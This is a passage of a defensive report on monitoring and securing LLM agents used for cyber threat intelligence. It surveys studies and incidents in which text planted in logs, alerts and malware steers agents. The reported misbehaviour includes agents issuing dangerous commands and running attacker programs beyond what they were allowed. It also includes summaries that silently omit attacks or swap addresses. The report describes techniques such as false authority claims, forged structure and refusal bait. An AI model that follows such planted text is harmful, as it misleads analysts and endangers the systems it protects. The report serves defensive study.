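# Monitoring and securing LLM agents used for cyber threat intelligence

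## Threat intelligence work and the agents that now do part of it

Cyber threat intelligence (CTI) is information about attackers, their methods and their infrastructure, collected and analysed to help organisations prevent or respond to attacks. For example, a bank's CTI team might learn from a partner that a criminal group is sending fake invoices from a certain domain. The team could then check whether any of the bank's staff received one, block the domain and warn other banks.

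Much of this work is reading and looking things up, and security teams now give parts of it to agents built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An agent is software in which an LLM chooses actions step by step, calls tools and reads their results. Much of the text it reads comes from the attackers under study. Attackers who expect an agent to read their text can write it to influence the agent, so security teams need to monitor the agent and limit what it can do.

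### The intelligence cycle and its formats

Analysts describe CTI work as a cycle. A team collects raw material, which may be its own logs, a suspicious file, a commercial feed, a government advisory or posts from a criminal forum. It processes that material by decoding it, translating it and putting it into a common format. Analysis turns the result into a judgement about who is probably behind an attack and what they want. The team shares the judgement with the people who need it, and someone acts on it, for instance by blocking an address. Whatever turns up after the block goes back in as new raw material. (Textbook versions usually put a planning stage first and stop at sharing.)

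The smallest unit of this work is the indicator, an observable sign of an attack. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), a manual from the US standards institute NIST, gives as examples the address of a server that controls infected machines, a suspicious domain name, the hash of a malicious file (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) and the subject line of a malicious email, which is ordinary prose written by the attacker.

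Indicators often first appear in a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which gathers an organisation's logs and raises an alert when they match a rule. The people who watch those alerts work in a security operations centre (SOC) and are the main customers of most CTI teams.

Teams share intelligence between organisations using STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard machine-readable format. OASIS, the standards body that maintains STIX, published version 2.1 after its members approved it in June 2021 (OASIS, 2021). A STIX record is a set of named fields. The sample indicator in OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025) concerns a trojan called Poison Ivy. One field holds a pattern that a security tool can match automatically, here a file with a particular hash. Another gives the date from which the indicator is valid, and a third, the description,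 identifies the file as part of Poison Ivy in a plain English sentence. Security tools can ignore the description when they match the pattern, but an LLM reads both.

Teams also label intelligence to show how widely it may be shared. The usual labels come from the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a standard from FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, adopted it in November 2022, according to the agency's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage*. TLP:RED restricts information to the individual recipients. TLP:AMBER lets them share it with colleagues and clients who need to know, while TLP:AMBER+STRICT excludes clients. TLP:GREEN allows sharing within a wider community but not in public, and TLP:CLEAR sets no limit. Anyone who wants to share more widely than the label allows has to ask the source. FIRST wrote these rules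 for sharing between people and left their use in automated exchanges to whoever designs the exchange. The standard does not mention agents that copy an AMBER+STRICT report into a model running on another company's servers.

### The agent loop, and why text can steer it

An LLM by itself only takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when it runs in a loop. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 peer-reviewed papers, calls this loop observe, reason and act.

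The loop starts with a context, which is all the text the model receives at once. At first the context holds the team's standing instructions and a task. The model reads it and outputs a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its parameters, such as a request to look up one address in a database. The model cannot carry out the call itself, so ordinary software around it does, often through a connector, which is software that gives the agent access to an outside service. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools. The software then adds the result to the context, and the model reads the whole context again before it outputs another call or a final answer. A single investigation can repeat this loop many times.

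An LLM receives everything in its context as one sequence. Software inserts markers to show which text came from the operator, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give the operator's words priority. But the markers are part of the same sequence, and the priority is a learned behavior that no mechanism enforces. With a database, a programmer can send a query and the values to search for separately, and the database will then never run a value as a command. Today's LLMs offer no equivalent guarantee. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents and of security uses for them, calls the resulting failure "instruction boundary collapse", meaning that the system stops keeping instructions separate from the material they are about.

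Prompt injection exploits this with text that an attacker writes so that the model will treat it as an instruction, although nobody with authority over the agent gave it. In direct prompt injection, the attacker enters the text as a user. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves it in material the agent will later read, such as a web page, log entry or file, and needs no access to the agent. A CTI agent's users are normally the team's own analysts, so indirect injection is the main worry.

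### One alert through the example agent

The example agent in this report is hypothetical and does not represent any particular product. It takes an alert from the SIEM, looks up the address in the alert with outside services, retrieves earlier reports from the team's own store, writes an assessment and a STIX record, and proposes a firewall block. It cannot change the firewall itself, and an analyst has to approve the proposal.

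At 02:14 the SIEM raises an alert. A laptop in the accounts department has contacted the address 203.0.113.45 eleven times in an hour, at even intervals, as malware often does when checking in with its controller. The alert also includes the domain name, the requested path, the user agent and the name of the file that the requesting program ran from. The agent looks up the address in a reputation service and the domain in a registration database, then searches the store and finds two earlier reports that mention the same domain. It writes, with medium confidence, that the laptop probably carries a known family of malware, drafts a STIX indicator labelled TLP:GREEN, and proposes blocking the address. The analyst on duty has the proposal by 02:16.

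| Step | Who could have written the incoming text | What a wrong output would cause |
|---|---|---|
| Read the alert | The team or a supplier wrote the rule, and network equipment recorded the times and addresses. The attacker may have chosen the domain, the path, the program's name and the file name. | The agent closes a real intrusion as harmless, or investigates the wrong thing. |
| Look up the address and domain | The service's staff, other customers who submit votes or comments, and whoever registered the domain, quite possibly the attacker. | The agent takes a hostile address for a clean one, or the reverse. A badly chosen query also shows an outside company what the team is investigating. |
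| Retrieve earlier reports | The team's analysts, its partners, security companies, and anyone whose blog or feed the team stores. | The agent ties the alert to the wrong group or the wrong malware. |
| Write the assessment | Nobody new. The model works from everything it has already read. | An analyst trusts a confident mistake. |
| Write the STIX record | Nobody new, though the description may repeat an attacker's words. | Partners import a false indicator, or restricted details go out under too loose a label. |
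| Propose the block | Nobody new. | The firewall cuts off a service the business depends on, or the attacker stays connected. |

Some parts of an alert are more trustworthy than others. The organisation's own equipment produced the timestamp, but an intruder may have chosen the file name. Johnson and colleagues list domain names, host names, file names, command history and network packet payloads among the ordinary contents of security logs. Someone who has broken into a machine can set most of these, and hiding an instruction in one of them is called log injection.

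The lookups and the stored reports sometimes offer independent confirmation, but a partner's report and a commercial feed may both go back to the same blog post, and the agent then counts one source as two. Johnson and colleagues raised this problem for human readers in 2016, noting that when contributors stay anonymous, a recipient may be unable to tell whether information came from several independent sources. Knowledge poisoning, which means planting false documents where an agent will retrieve them, exploits this problem and requires no hidden instructions, only a false statement that the agent believes.

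Most of the damage would happen in the last three steps, even though no outside text arrives during them. Earlier text stays in the context as the run continues, so a sentence in a file name read at 02:14 is still there when the model chooses what to block. An analyst who checks only the final proposal sees an address and a plausible reason for blocking it, but not where that reason came from. The STIX record could also spread the problem to a partner, whose agent may take in the description field as input the next morning.

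NIST's guide tells organisations to confirm, before they act on threat information, that it is correct and relevant and that they understand the risks of acting and of not acting. That duty was written with people in mind. When an agent drafts the block in two minutes, the analyst is still responsible for these checks but has read less of the material behind the decision. The harm a wrong proposal can do then depends largely on the permissions that the surrounding software gives the agent.

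### How this differs from an office assistant

An assistant that summarises a manager's email runs the same loop and has the same weakness, and strangers can write to it too, but it is exposed to far less hostile text. Most of what it reads comes from colleagues and customers, and a filter can discard the occasional hostile message without the manager losing anything.

A CTI team cannot discard hostile material, because phishing emails, malware, ransom notes and domain names are its evidence. The *SANS 2025 CTI Survey* (2025), an annual poll of the profession by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found that 90% of respondents collected external data and 64% used internal sources. Much of the external data is other people's writing about attackers. An honest report on an intrusion will quote the intruder's commands and lures at length, and one on prompt injection may well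 contain examples of it. A filter that looks for hostile text would therefore also block a lot of good intelligence.

Attackers also have an unusually direct interest in misleading the agent that reads their material. If the example agent calls an intruder's file harmless, the intruder gets more time on the network, whereas few people who email an office have much to gain from confusing its assistant.

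### How far teams have deployed such agents

Security teams are under pressure to automate because they receive so many alerts. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that enterprises receive more than 3,000 alerts a day and that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. The first figure does not hold for every organisation. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a survey from the vendor Prophet Security, gives a median of roughly 100 alerts a day.

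The best recent figure for AI use in CTI comes from the SANS Institute's *91% of CISOs Value Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026), which announces a survey of 401 professionals conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. The survey found that 45% of organisations used AI in their CTI programmes, up from a little over a third in the previous year's survey. They used it mainly to summarise data and write reports, and kept people in the loop.

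SOCs report wider use. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. The rest used them individually, without consistent checks. Crowley describes the risk as "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge". Security companies sponsored both surveys.

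None of these figures measures agent use specifically. Respondents count as using AI if they paste a log into a chatbot or if their antivirus runs an old statistical classifier. An agent like the one above needs standing connections to the SIEM and the report store, so it would most likely fall within Crowley's 36%, which also includes many things that are not agents. For CTI programmes, 45% is best read as an upper limit on agent use among those respondents at the start of 2026. The true share was probably well below that, because the main uses were summaries and report writing.

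AI use appears to have grown quickly since then. Bromiley (2026), *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, covers a separate SANS survey of 536 practitioners and was published in July. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges*, the survey found that 78% of organisations were actively using AI in their security strategy, up from 50% in 2025. The share reporting significant shortcomings in threat detection and response also rose, from 45% to 63%. Bromiley works for Prophet Security, which links the company to two of the surveys here. The company's own survey, published in August, found that 40% of 250 respondents were running AI in their SOC and another 56% were evaluating or piloting it. It also found that 46% of the teams that built their own AI tools had since scrapped or replaced them, which does not help the seller's general case for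 AI.

Satisfaction with AI lags behind its use. The SOC-CMM 2026 Maturity Report surveyed roughly 200 SOCs between late January and mid-March. According to CyberSensus's summary, 10% said AI had delivered excellent value, 19% said good value, and 71% said some or none.

The research literature counts papers about agents, not deployments. Nie and colleagues reviewed work published from January 2023 to March 2026 and concluded that the field had built agents able to act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour. The SOC surveys give little reason to assume that commercial products are better than published prototypes in this respect, although they may be. Fewer than half of the SOCs that use AI have given it a defined place in their work.

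## Instructions hidden in logs and alerts

An outsider can put text into an organisation's logs without breaking into anything, because logs record what outsiders try to do. When someone tries to log in to a server under a made-up username, the server rejects the attempt and logs the username, and the SIEM collects that record. If the attempt raises an alert, or an analyst asks the agent about recent failed logins, the agent's software copies the record, including the made-up username, into the model's context.

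*Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, first published by the security company LevelBlue in September 2025, describes tests in which one of the company's consultants hid instructions in log entries. On a web server, the consultant put an instruction in the user agent, the string with which a browser identifies itself, and then in the address of the requested page. On SSH, a remote login service, the consultant put it in the username. A model acting as a SOC assistant then summarised the log entries. Each time, it replaced the attacker's real IP address with a false one and did not mention the change.

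The remaining demonstration used failed Windows logins. The consultant found that the log kept at least 120 characters of the username and another 120 of the domain name. The username limit given in online documentation was 20 characters, which would have left little room for an instruction. When the instruction was split across both fields, the model's summary listed a payroll workstation as the source of the attempt and recommended investigating the false address. The true workstation name and address were still in the log entry, a few lines below the injected text, so an analyst who opened the entry could have noticed the mismatch, but the summary alone gave no reason to suspect it.

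The consultant asked Microsoft about the long fields before publishing. According to LevelBlue's *Scenario 3*, a 2026 follow-up, Microsoft decided that the issue did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing. The decision is defensible for Windows, since a log that cut usernames short would lose evidence, but it leaves agent developers to handle the problem. LevelBlue withheld the models' names and published only one response per attempt, so its demonstrations show that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

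### The fields an outsider can write

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, list the log fields that a remote attacker with no account can fill, including page addresses, user agents, submitted data, domain lookups and attempted usernames. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, adds application errors, because programs usually copy the input that caused an error into the error message. Cloud storage logs have the same weakness because, as *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) notes, whoever writes or requests a stored object chooses its name. The paper adds that decoys increase the risk. A decoy is a fake resource that defenders set up for intruders to touch, so an intruder who recognises one can leave text there and expect a defender to read it.

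| Source of the record | Text the attacker chooses | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Web server or firewall | Page address, request parameters, user agent, submitted data | The ability to send a request |
| Login service | Username and, on Windows, the domain | The ability to attempt a login |
| DNS server | The name to look up | The ability to send a query |
| Mail system | Subject line and other headers | An email address to write to |
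| Application error log | The input that caused the error | A public form or an ordinary user account |
| Cloud storage log | Object names and request parameters | The ability to request or write an object |
| Compromised computer | Program path, command line, details of scheduled tasks | A foothold on the machine |

The text of a blocked request can still reach an agent through the logs. In August 2026 the security company Tenet demonstrated an attack that works this way, which it calls GhostJacking. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports that when the firewall service Cloudflare blocks the hostile request, it logs the request word for word. An analyst later asks an agent to review that log entry.

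A SIEM may shorten, rename or drop fields, which can spoil an injected instruction or, occasionally, help it. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, catalogues which outsider-controlled fields survive a real company's production SIEM, then tests whether text in each one reaches and steers an agent. The poster's abstract gives no rates. A team can check which fields reach the model in its own pipeline by sending a harmless marked string through each one.

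### Four kinds of attack on one small model

In a May 2026 study, Pandey and Bhujang tested how a model responds to hostile text in the logs it reads. They generated 200 logs for each test condition, 120 recording attacks and 80 harmless, with field names and attack scenarios modelled on two public research datasets. They added hostile text to one outsider-controlled field in every malicious log and gave the logs to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model had to label each log, summarise it or recommend a response, and could not call tools or take any action. They counted the hostile text as successful if the model labelled a malicious log benign, omitted or played down the attack in its summary, or recommended doing nothing.

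They tried four classes of text:

- A direct override tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions.
- A false claim of authority poses as a note from a security administrator who has already cleared the entry.
- Forged structure imitates the marker that ends the log and puts a fake verdict after it.
- An obfuscated payload dresses an instruction up as encoded data.

They tested three defences against these, along with a plain prompt that had none. Tagging put each field value between markers and labelled the values as untrusted data. A keyword filter, used with tagging, replaced suspicious phrases before the model received them. Constrained output, also used with tagging, limited the answer to a few permitted forms, such as a fixed list of labels. All three are prompt-level defences, meaning that they change what the model receives or the form of its answer, but not its access to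 data and tools.

Obfuscated payloads failed everywhere. Direct overrides never worked in classification and reached at most 15% in the other tasks. The remaining two classes did much better, as the success rates show:

| Task and attack | Plain prompt | Tags | Tags and filter | Tags and constrained output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification, forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
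| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation, forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| Average over all four attack classes | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

Each figure is based on 120 malicious logs, so the margin of error is roughly seven to nine percentage points, and small differences between neighbouring cells mean little.

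Half of the attacks averaged in the last row hardly worked under any prompt, and including them makes constrained output look like the strongest defence. For false authority and forged structure alone, average success falls from about 50% with the plain prompt to 33% with tags, 22.5% with the filter and 23.5% with constrained output. The filter and constrained output are therefore about equally effective against these two attacks, each cutting success by a little more than half.

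Pandey and Bhujang attribute the failure of direct overrides to safety training against a very well-known phrase. Their simulated analyst, built from the results of earlier papers, predicted a 92% success rate for direct overrides in classification, but the rate with the real model was 0%. A team that tests its agent only with the well-known phrase will probably find it safe, without learning whether it resists false authority or forged structure.

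These results all come from one small, old model reading synthetic logs, and the attacker could not see a result and try again. The percentages will not carry over to another model.

### Summaries that leave the attack out

Models did much worse on summaries than on any other task. Summarising a log involves the single decision needed to label it, plus choices about which evidence to mention and how strongly to state it. Hostile text can affect each of these.

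This makes the failures hard to spot automatically. Suppose a team monitors its agent by searching the output for malicious events that the agent has called benign. In the condition where forged structure succeeded 96% of the time, Pandey and Bhujang counted explicit benign labels in 0% of summaries. The model had omitted the attack, softened its description or concluded that nobody needed to act, and a search for a label finds none of those. (Their count must have been stricter than a plain word search, since the one successful output they print does contain the word "benign". A word search would catch some cases, but it cannot catch an omission.)

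A more useful check compares the summary with the log. Software can test whether the source address is the same in both, which would have exposed all of LevelBlue's altered summaries. It can also test whether the summary mentions the rule that raised the alert. Pandey and Bhujang suggest making the model cite the fields that support any judgement that an alert is benign.

Reading the model's explanation is a weaker safeguard than it seems. For *The Weight of Evidence*, another DEF CON 34 poster, Wilson, who works at Microsoft, built a representative triage agent and altered one piece of evidence per trial. A single attacker-controlled field could change the verdict while the reasoning stayed coherent. Wilson advises teams to prioritize watching for silent closures over noisy escalations. An analyst will catch the mistake when reviewing a false alarm, but may never see an alert the agent has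 closed.

### When the agent can run commands

Shah's LogJack benchmark, run on 9 and 10 April 2026, tested agents that could run system commands as well as write text. Shah placed 32 hostile texts in cloud logs, error reports and build output, added 10 harmless controls, and asked eight models to investigate. The test software intercepted every command before it could take effect. Each model saw each text five times, giving 160 attack trials per model. The main measure was how often an agent's first dangerous command exactly matched the attacker's.

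When the prompt told agents that they could investigate and fix problems, attack success rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. The rate was 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and slightly above 50% for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Six of the eight models issued commands that would have downloaded and run the attacker's code or otherwise given the attacker access to the machine. Most of the successful texts imitated the repair notes that operations staff write, with invented procedure numbers, and contained nothing that looked like an attempt to override the agent's instructions. GPT-4o resisted one crude text in all five trials but followed a disguised one in all five.

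Shah then added a sentence to the prompt telling the agents to report their findings and not to carry out any fixes. Llama's rate of command execution dropped to 30.0%, Gemini's to 1.9%, and every other model's to below 1%. But Shah didn't measure whether the reports were accurate, and an agent that runs no commands can still write the kind of misleading summary that Pandey and Bhujang measured. Such summaries are the main risk for the example agent, because it can only propose a block.

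Recognising an attack did not always stop a model from acting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the hostile text in 115 of 160 trials and never copied the attacker's command, yet it issued dangerous commands of its own in 31 trials. It issued none on the harmless controls, so the hostile logs probably influenced it. Gemini once removed a suspicious web address from an injected command and ran the rest. Some models issued dangerous commands even without an attacker. Llama did so on 44% of the harmless controls and Claude Opus 4.6 on 18%. Some of these controls recorded repairs that staff had already completed.

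Sonnet's 0% applies only to Shah's 32 texts and doesn't show that the model is immune. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, Tenet reported a 90% success rate four months later against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the same Sonnet 4.6. The injected text was in the user agent of a blocked request and was written to look like a security scanner's finding. In Tenet's demonstration, the agent had permission to change the records that direct a domain's traffic, and it responded to the fake finding by pointing them at the attacker. Differences in the agents and tasks may explain part of the gap, as may Tenet's use of a second AI agent to refine the wording after each refusal, which SecurityWeek reports. Tenet sells protection against this sort of attack and ran the test in its own lab, so the exact rate should be treated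 with some caution.

### How much else the model is reading

Whether a hostile log entry succeeds also depends on what else is in the context. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* reports 2,250 runs of a retrieval-based log summariser, using five small open models from 2023 and 2024. The injected text, hidden in a user agent, was meant to make the summary tell its reader to report the incident to the attacker's email address. It succeeded in 16.1% of runs overall, but in 60.4% when the store held only ten logs, one of them hostile.

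With 50 logs and one hostile entry, the retrieval step passed that entry to the model every time, but the attack never worked. With 100 logs, the retrieval step never picked the entry, so the attack's 0% success rate there is not evidence that the models resisted it. Repeating the hostile entry made retrieval more likely but weakened the attack in small batches, where its success rate fell to 13.6%.

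Log volume is not reliable protection against hidden instructions. The example agent, like a human analyst, narrows its search to a handful of relevant records when it investigates an alert. It also has few records to read on a quiet night or at a small company. Pandey and Bhujang gave their model a single log at a time, which is the narrowest case possible and may be one reason their rates are so high.

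### What tagging, filtering and constrained output can do

Tagging adds almost no overhead and is worth doing. It cut false authority in classification from 68% to 15%, the largest single improvement in Pandey and Bhujang's results. It did little against forged structure, perhaps because that attack imitates the markers tagging relies on.

Filters do worst against text that looks like an ordinary log. Shah tested commercial and open-source guardrails, which are classifiers meant to detect prompt injection, on the 32 hostile texts. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught one, the text with the most blatant override. Google's Model Armor caught none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI caught one but also flagged a harmless control, and Amazon's guardrail did not inspect tool results. The guardrails that did inspect the texts detected them once Shah removed the surrounding log format, so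 the timestamps and service names had been enough to hide them. When Shah reported this to Google, the company replied that bypasses of this kind fall outside its reward programme.

An attacker can also split an instruction across several log entries, so that a filter checking each entry separately finds nothing wrong. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three production models in July 2026, and the split instructions succeeded 76.4% of the time. Undivided attacks averaged 83.4% with no defence in place. Filtering, a hardened prompt and output checks together reduced attack success by 90.4%, to 8.4%. That is far better than any single measure achieved in Pandey and Bhujang's study, but an attacker can send thousands of requests very cheaply, and at 8.4% many would still succeed.

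Filters built around the structure of the data may work better. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which planted log data led IT operations agents to compromise their own systems. In that experiment, a filter of this kind blocked the attacks without hurting normal performance. Threat intelligence is probably a harder case, because free text, which an operations agent can often do without, is part of a CTI team's evidence.

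The results for constrained output appear to conflict. In Pandey and Bhujang's classification task, it had a higher failure rate against false authority than tags alone (33% compared with 15%), although it included the same tags. They suggest that the constraint applies only after the model has read the false claim, and that having so few answers to choose from lets the claim tip more decisions towards benign, but they did not test this separately. *The Dark Side of Autonomy* (Nakajima, 2026) found a large benefit when attacking a forensic agent running on four models, with 50 trials for each combination of model and prompt. With a prompt that set out the steps and required a fixed set of fields, the attack succeeded in 12% of trials on gpt-oss-120B and 0% on the other three models. With looser prompts, it succeeded in up to 100% of trials on qwen3-235B.

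Constraining an agent's output to a form with named fields can stop it from producing something outside the form, such as an attacker's message or a command, but does not protect against a false answer that fits. Nakajima's hostile text was an instruction to reply with a set all-clear sentence, which does not fit such a form. Pandey and Bhujang's text was an instruction to give the label "benign", which is one of the permitted answers.

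None of these defences deals with hostile text that contains no instruction. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested newer Google models on simulated alerts in November 2026, with a prompt that told them to treat every field as untrusted. Fixed phrases that read like instructions made Gemini 3.1 flash-lite close one attack and Gemini 4 none. Canale then had an attacking model write plausible cover stories into the fields an intruder controls, such as a command line suggesting that the reliability team had approved a debugging tool for an urgent fix. Excluding attacks that each model had already closed without these stories, flash-lite closed 22% at the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed 17% at the first attempt and no more within four.

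A cover story is a false statement about the event. Correctly tagging it as data does not help, because the agent's job is to assess such statements. A filter will also miss it, since it contains no suspicious phrase. The agent can reject the story only by checking it against a record the intruder could not write, such as the team's own list of approved changes. Without that check, something outside the model has to decide which alerts the agent may close.

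## Malware written to mislead or stop an AI analyst

The alert from the accounts laptop includes the name of the program that contacted the suspicious address, but not the program itself. Suppose the team adds a tool that lets the example agent fetch the file and work out what it does. The attacker wrote the whole file, so the agent now reads far more hostile material than a username or user agent could hold. Some malware authors already put text in their files for AI analysts to read.

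### How an agent examines a sample

Language models are poorly suited to raw program code, so other tools usually turn a suspicious file, which analysts call a sample, into text first. In the simplest pipelines, software extracts the sample's readable text, sends it to a model once and gets back a verdict. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a more elaborate setup, in which the model uses a reverse-engineering tool through an MCP connector and chooses what to examine next. Some of these setups also let the model run shell commands, so it can start programs on the machine it is working from.

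| What the agent reads | Where the malware's author can put text |
|---|---|
| The source of a script | Comments, which do nothing when the script runs |
| Strings extracted from a compiled program | Any text stored in the file, even if the program never uses it |
| Decompiled code, which a tool reconstructs from the compiled program | Text that the code handles, and any function names left in the file |
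| Sandbox output, the record of what a sample did on an isolated machine | Messages the program prints, and the names and contents of files it creates |
| A software package | The documentation published with the code |

Attackers use this text for three purposes. Some try to make the model judge the file harmless. Others try to prevent a verdict by making the model refuse the job, abandon it or run out of context space. If the agent has a shell, an attacker may also try to make it run malicious code, so that the analysis itself causes the infection. Researchers have found the first two kinds of attempt in real malware. The best evidence that an agent will run a hostile program during a security review comes from a laboratory demonstration.

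### Four cases from real files

In early June 2025 an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a Windows program, named Skynet by its author, to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. Check Point found text in it meant to override a model's instructions and make it answer that it had detected no malware. When Check Point gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and gpt-4.1, both continued the analysis. The program was half finished. It printed the data it collected to the screen instead of sending it anywhere, and Check Point thought it looked like an experiment or a separate component.

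SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a much more capable program from a year later, a macOS backdoor that gives its operator a shell and can steal browser data and the file that stores saved passwords. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, links it with high confidence to North Korean activity. The backdoor contains 38 fabricated system messages about expired credentials, exhausted memory, a full disk and repeated failures. They are wrapped in markers that imitate the ones an analysis pipeline puts around sample data. A model that mistook the messages for output from its own software might cut the analysis short or give up.

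SentinelLABS analyzed the file statically (without running it) and did not report testing the messages against a model. VirusTotal's static engines still missed the sample on 23 June 2026, a month after its upload. That miss is a failure of conventional detection and doesn't show that the messages work.

Also in June 2026, the security company Socket reported malicious packages on PyPI, the public repository from which Python programmers install code. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* says the packages, some of which were infected versions of legitimate bioinformatics tools, ran data-stealing programs on developers' machines. According to SC Media, the hostile code began with text asking a model to help produce biological and nuclear weapons. Models usually decline such requests, and the attackers probably hoped that the refusal would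 end the scan. Socket called the text a "practical anti-analysis trick against naïve LLM-first triage systems", but it did not name a system that had failed and stressed that conventional detection still worked.

ESET's *GuardBreaker* mentions two packages that used other tricks. One, from the same campaign, contained an instruction to report it as clean. The other, from outside the campaign, repeated a stock phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context before the model reached the malicious script.

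In August 2026, ESET publicised a targeted attack that used the same refusal trick, which the company calls GuardBreaker. UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia, used a script against a target in Ukraine to download and install a loader, a small program that fetches further malware. A comment in the script asked for guidance on building a nuclear weapon. ESET infers that the group expected an AI system among the target's defences. This is plausible, since the group's malware checked for well-known analysis tools in other recent attacks. But ESET's evidence is the script itself, which does not show how any scanner responded to it.

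### How common the text is, and how often it works

Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, has searched for such text more systematically. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) examines it in 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. Talos searches file metadata for traces of AI, including text written to fool an AI scanner (Help Net Security, *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*, 2026). Because this search is targeted, the 84 samples can't be used to estimate how much malware contains such text. The search probably also misses text that looks like ordinary documentation.

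The survey gives better evidence of copying. The earliest of the four families, a simple remote-access script called FRUITSHELL, opens with a comment that describes it to AI readers as only a prime number generator, though it contains no code that generates primes. Over the following 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four actors. This copying is weak evidence that the comment works, because adding it takes a few seconds and people who copy it unchanged may never have tested it.

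In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Fetterman reports this figure without saying which models it covers, so a team cannot use it to estimate the risk to its own agent.

Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company found scripts on its hosting platform with thousands of lines of notices to AI, in several languages, claiming that the code was safe. Its researchers then added similar comments to 100 scripts they knew to be malicious or abusive, and gave them to seven unnamed models in 18,400 calls.

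Without added comments, the models detected 67.3% of the scripts on average. When comments made up less than 1% of the file, detection fell to 53.3%. When they made up more than 25%, it rose to 99%, because the models treated so many assurances as a sign of fraud. One of the cheaper models was especially easy to influence, and as few as 20 comments lowered its detection rate from 90% to 67%.

File size mattered more than the comments. The models caught nearly all malicious scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those over three megabytes, whether or not they contained comments. Size may also explain some of the fall behind the 53.3% figure. Twenty comments are a smaller share of a large file than of a small one, so the group with less than 1% comments probably contained more large files. An attacker who knows these results would do better to hide the malicious code in a large,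 legitimate library than to write a persuasive comment.

Researchers have much better evidence of attackers' intentions than of their success. No named product is known to have failed in any of the four cases, and the attack failed in the one case with a published test. But the lack of public failures is weak reassurance, because researchers usually study files that somebody caught. If an agent passes a malicious file as harmless, there may be no alert and no report. The tests by Talos and Cloudflare also show that text aimed at an AI analyst sometimes works. On this evidence, a team has little reason to buy a special product against it, but good reason to fix how its pipeline handles a missing or doubtful answer. The fix takes little work and also helps with ordinary crashes.

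### When the agent runs the attacker's program

An agent with shell access can do more damage than one that only gives a verdict. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of rapid AI deployment, demonstrated this in a project called Friendly Fire. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov published it on 8 July 2026.

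For its *Exploit Brief*, the AI Now Institute added hostile files to a copy of an ordinary open-source library and asked two coding agents to test the library's security. The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. Both were in a mode in which a classifier approves commands it considers safe, so that a person needn't approve each one. With all four models, the agent ran the hostile program on its own host machine without asking anyone.

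Khlaaf and Milanov developed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other three models. They report repeated successes but no success rate. In some runs Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files did not belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 noticed an inconsistency in the program, but both ran the program anyway. Shah's log tests showed a similar gap between noticing a problem and stopping.

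The result also weakens Fetterman's argument that text meant for a model must be in plain text and is therefore always detectable. A person or a scanner can read the text in the Friendly Fire files, but it looks like normal project documentation. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained any prompt injections, neither model found them. In a real project, however, where a maintainer had included a much cruder instruction telling AI agents to delete code, Claude Code stopped when it read the instruction, but some other agents did not.

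Khlaaf and Milanov ended the demonstration once the program had run, without trying to break out of a sandbox or move to other machines. They still recommend that nobody use an agent on untrusted data if it can run arbitrary code or reach critical systems, or if its output informs security decisions. The last condition would rule out almost every CTI agent, including the example agent. That condition goes further than their evidence, which concerns agents that could run code. The evidence more directly supports a narrower rule that an agent that reads samples should have no means of running them. If the team needs to see what a sample does, separate software can run it in a sandbox and give the agent the results.

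### A missing verdict is not a harmless one

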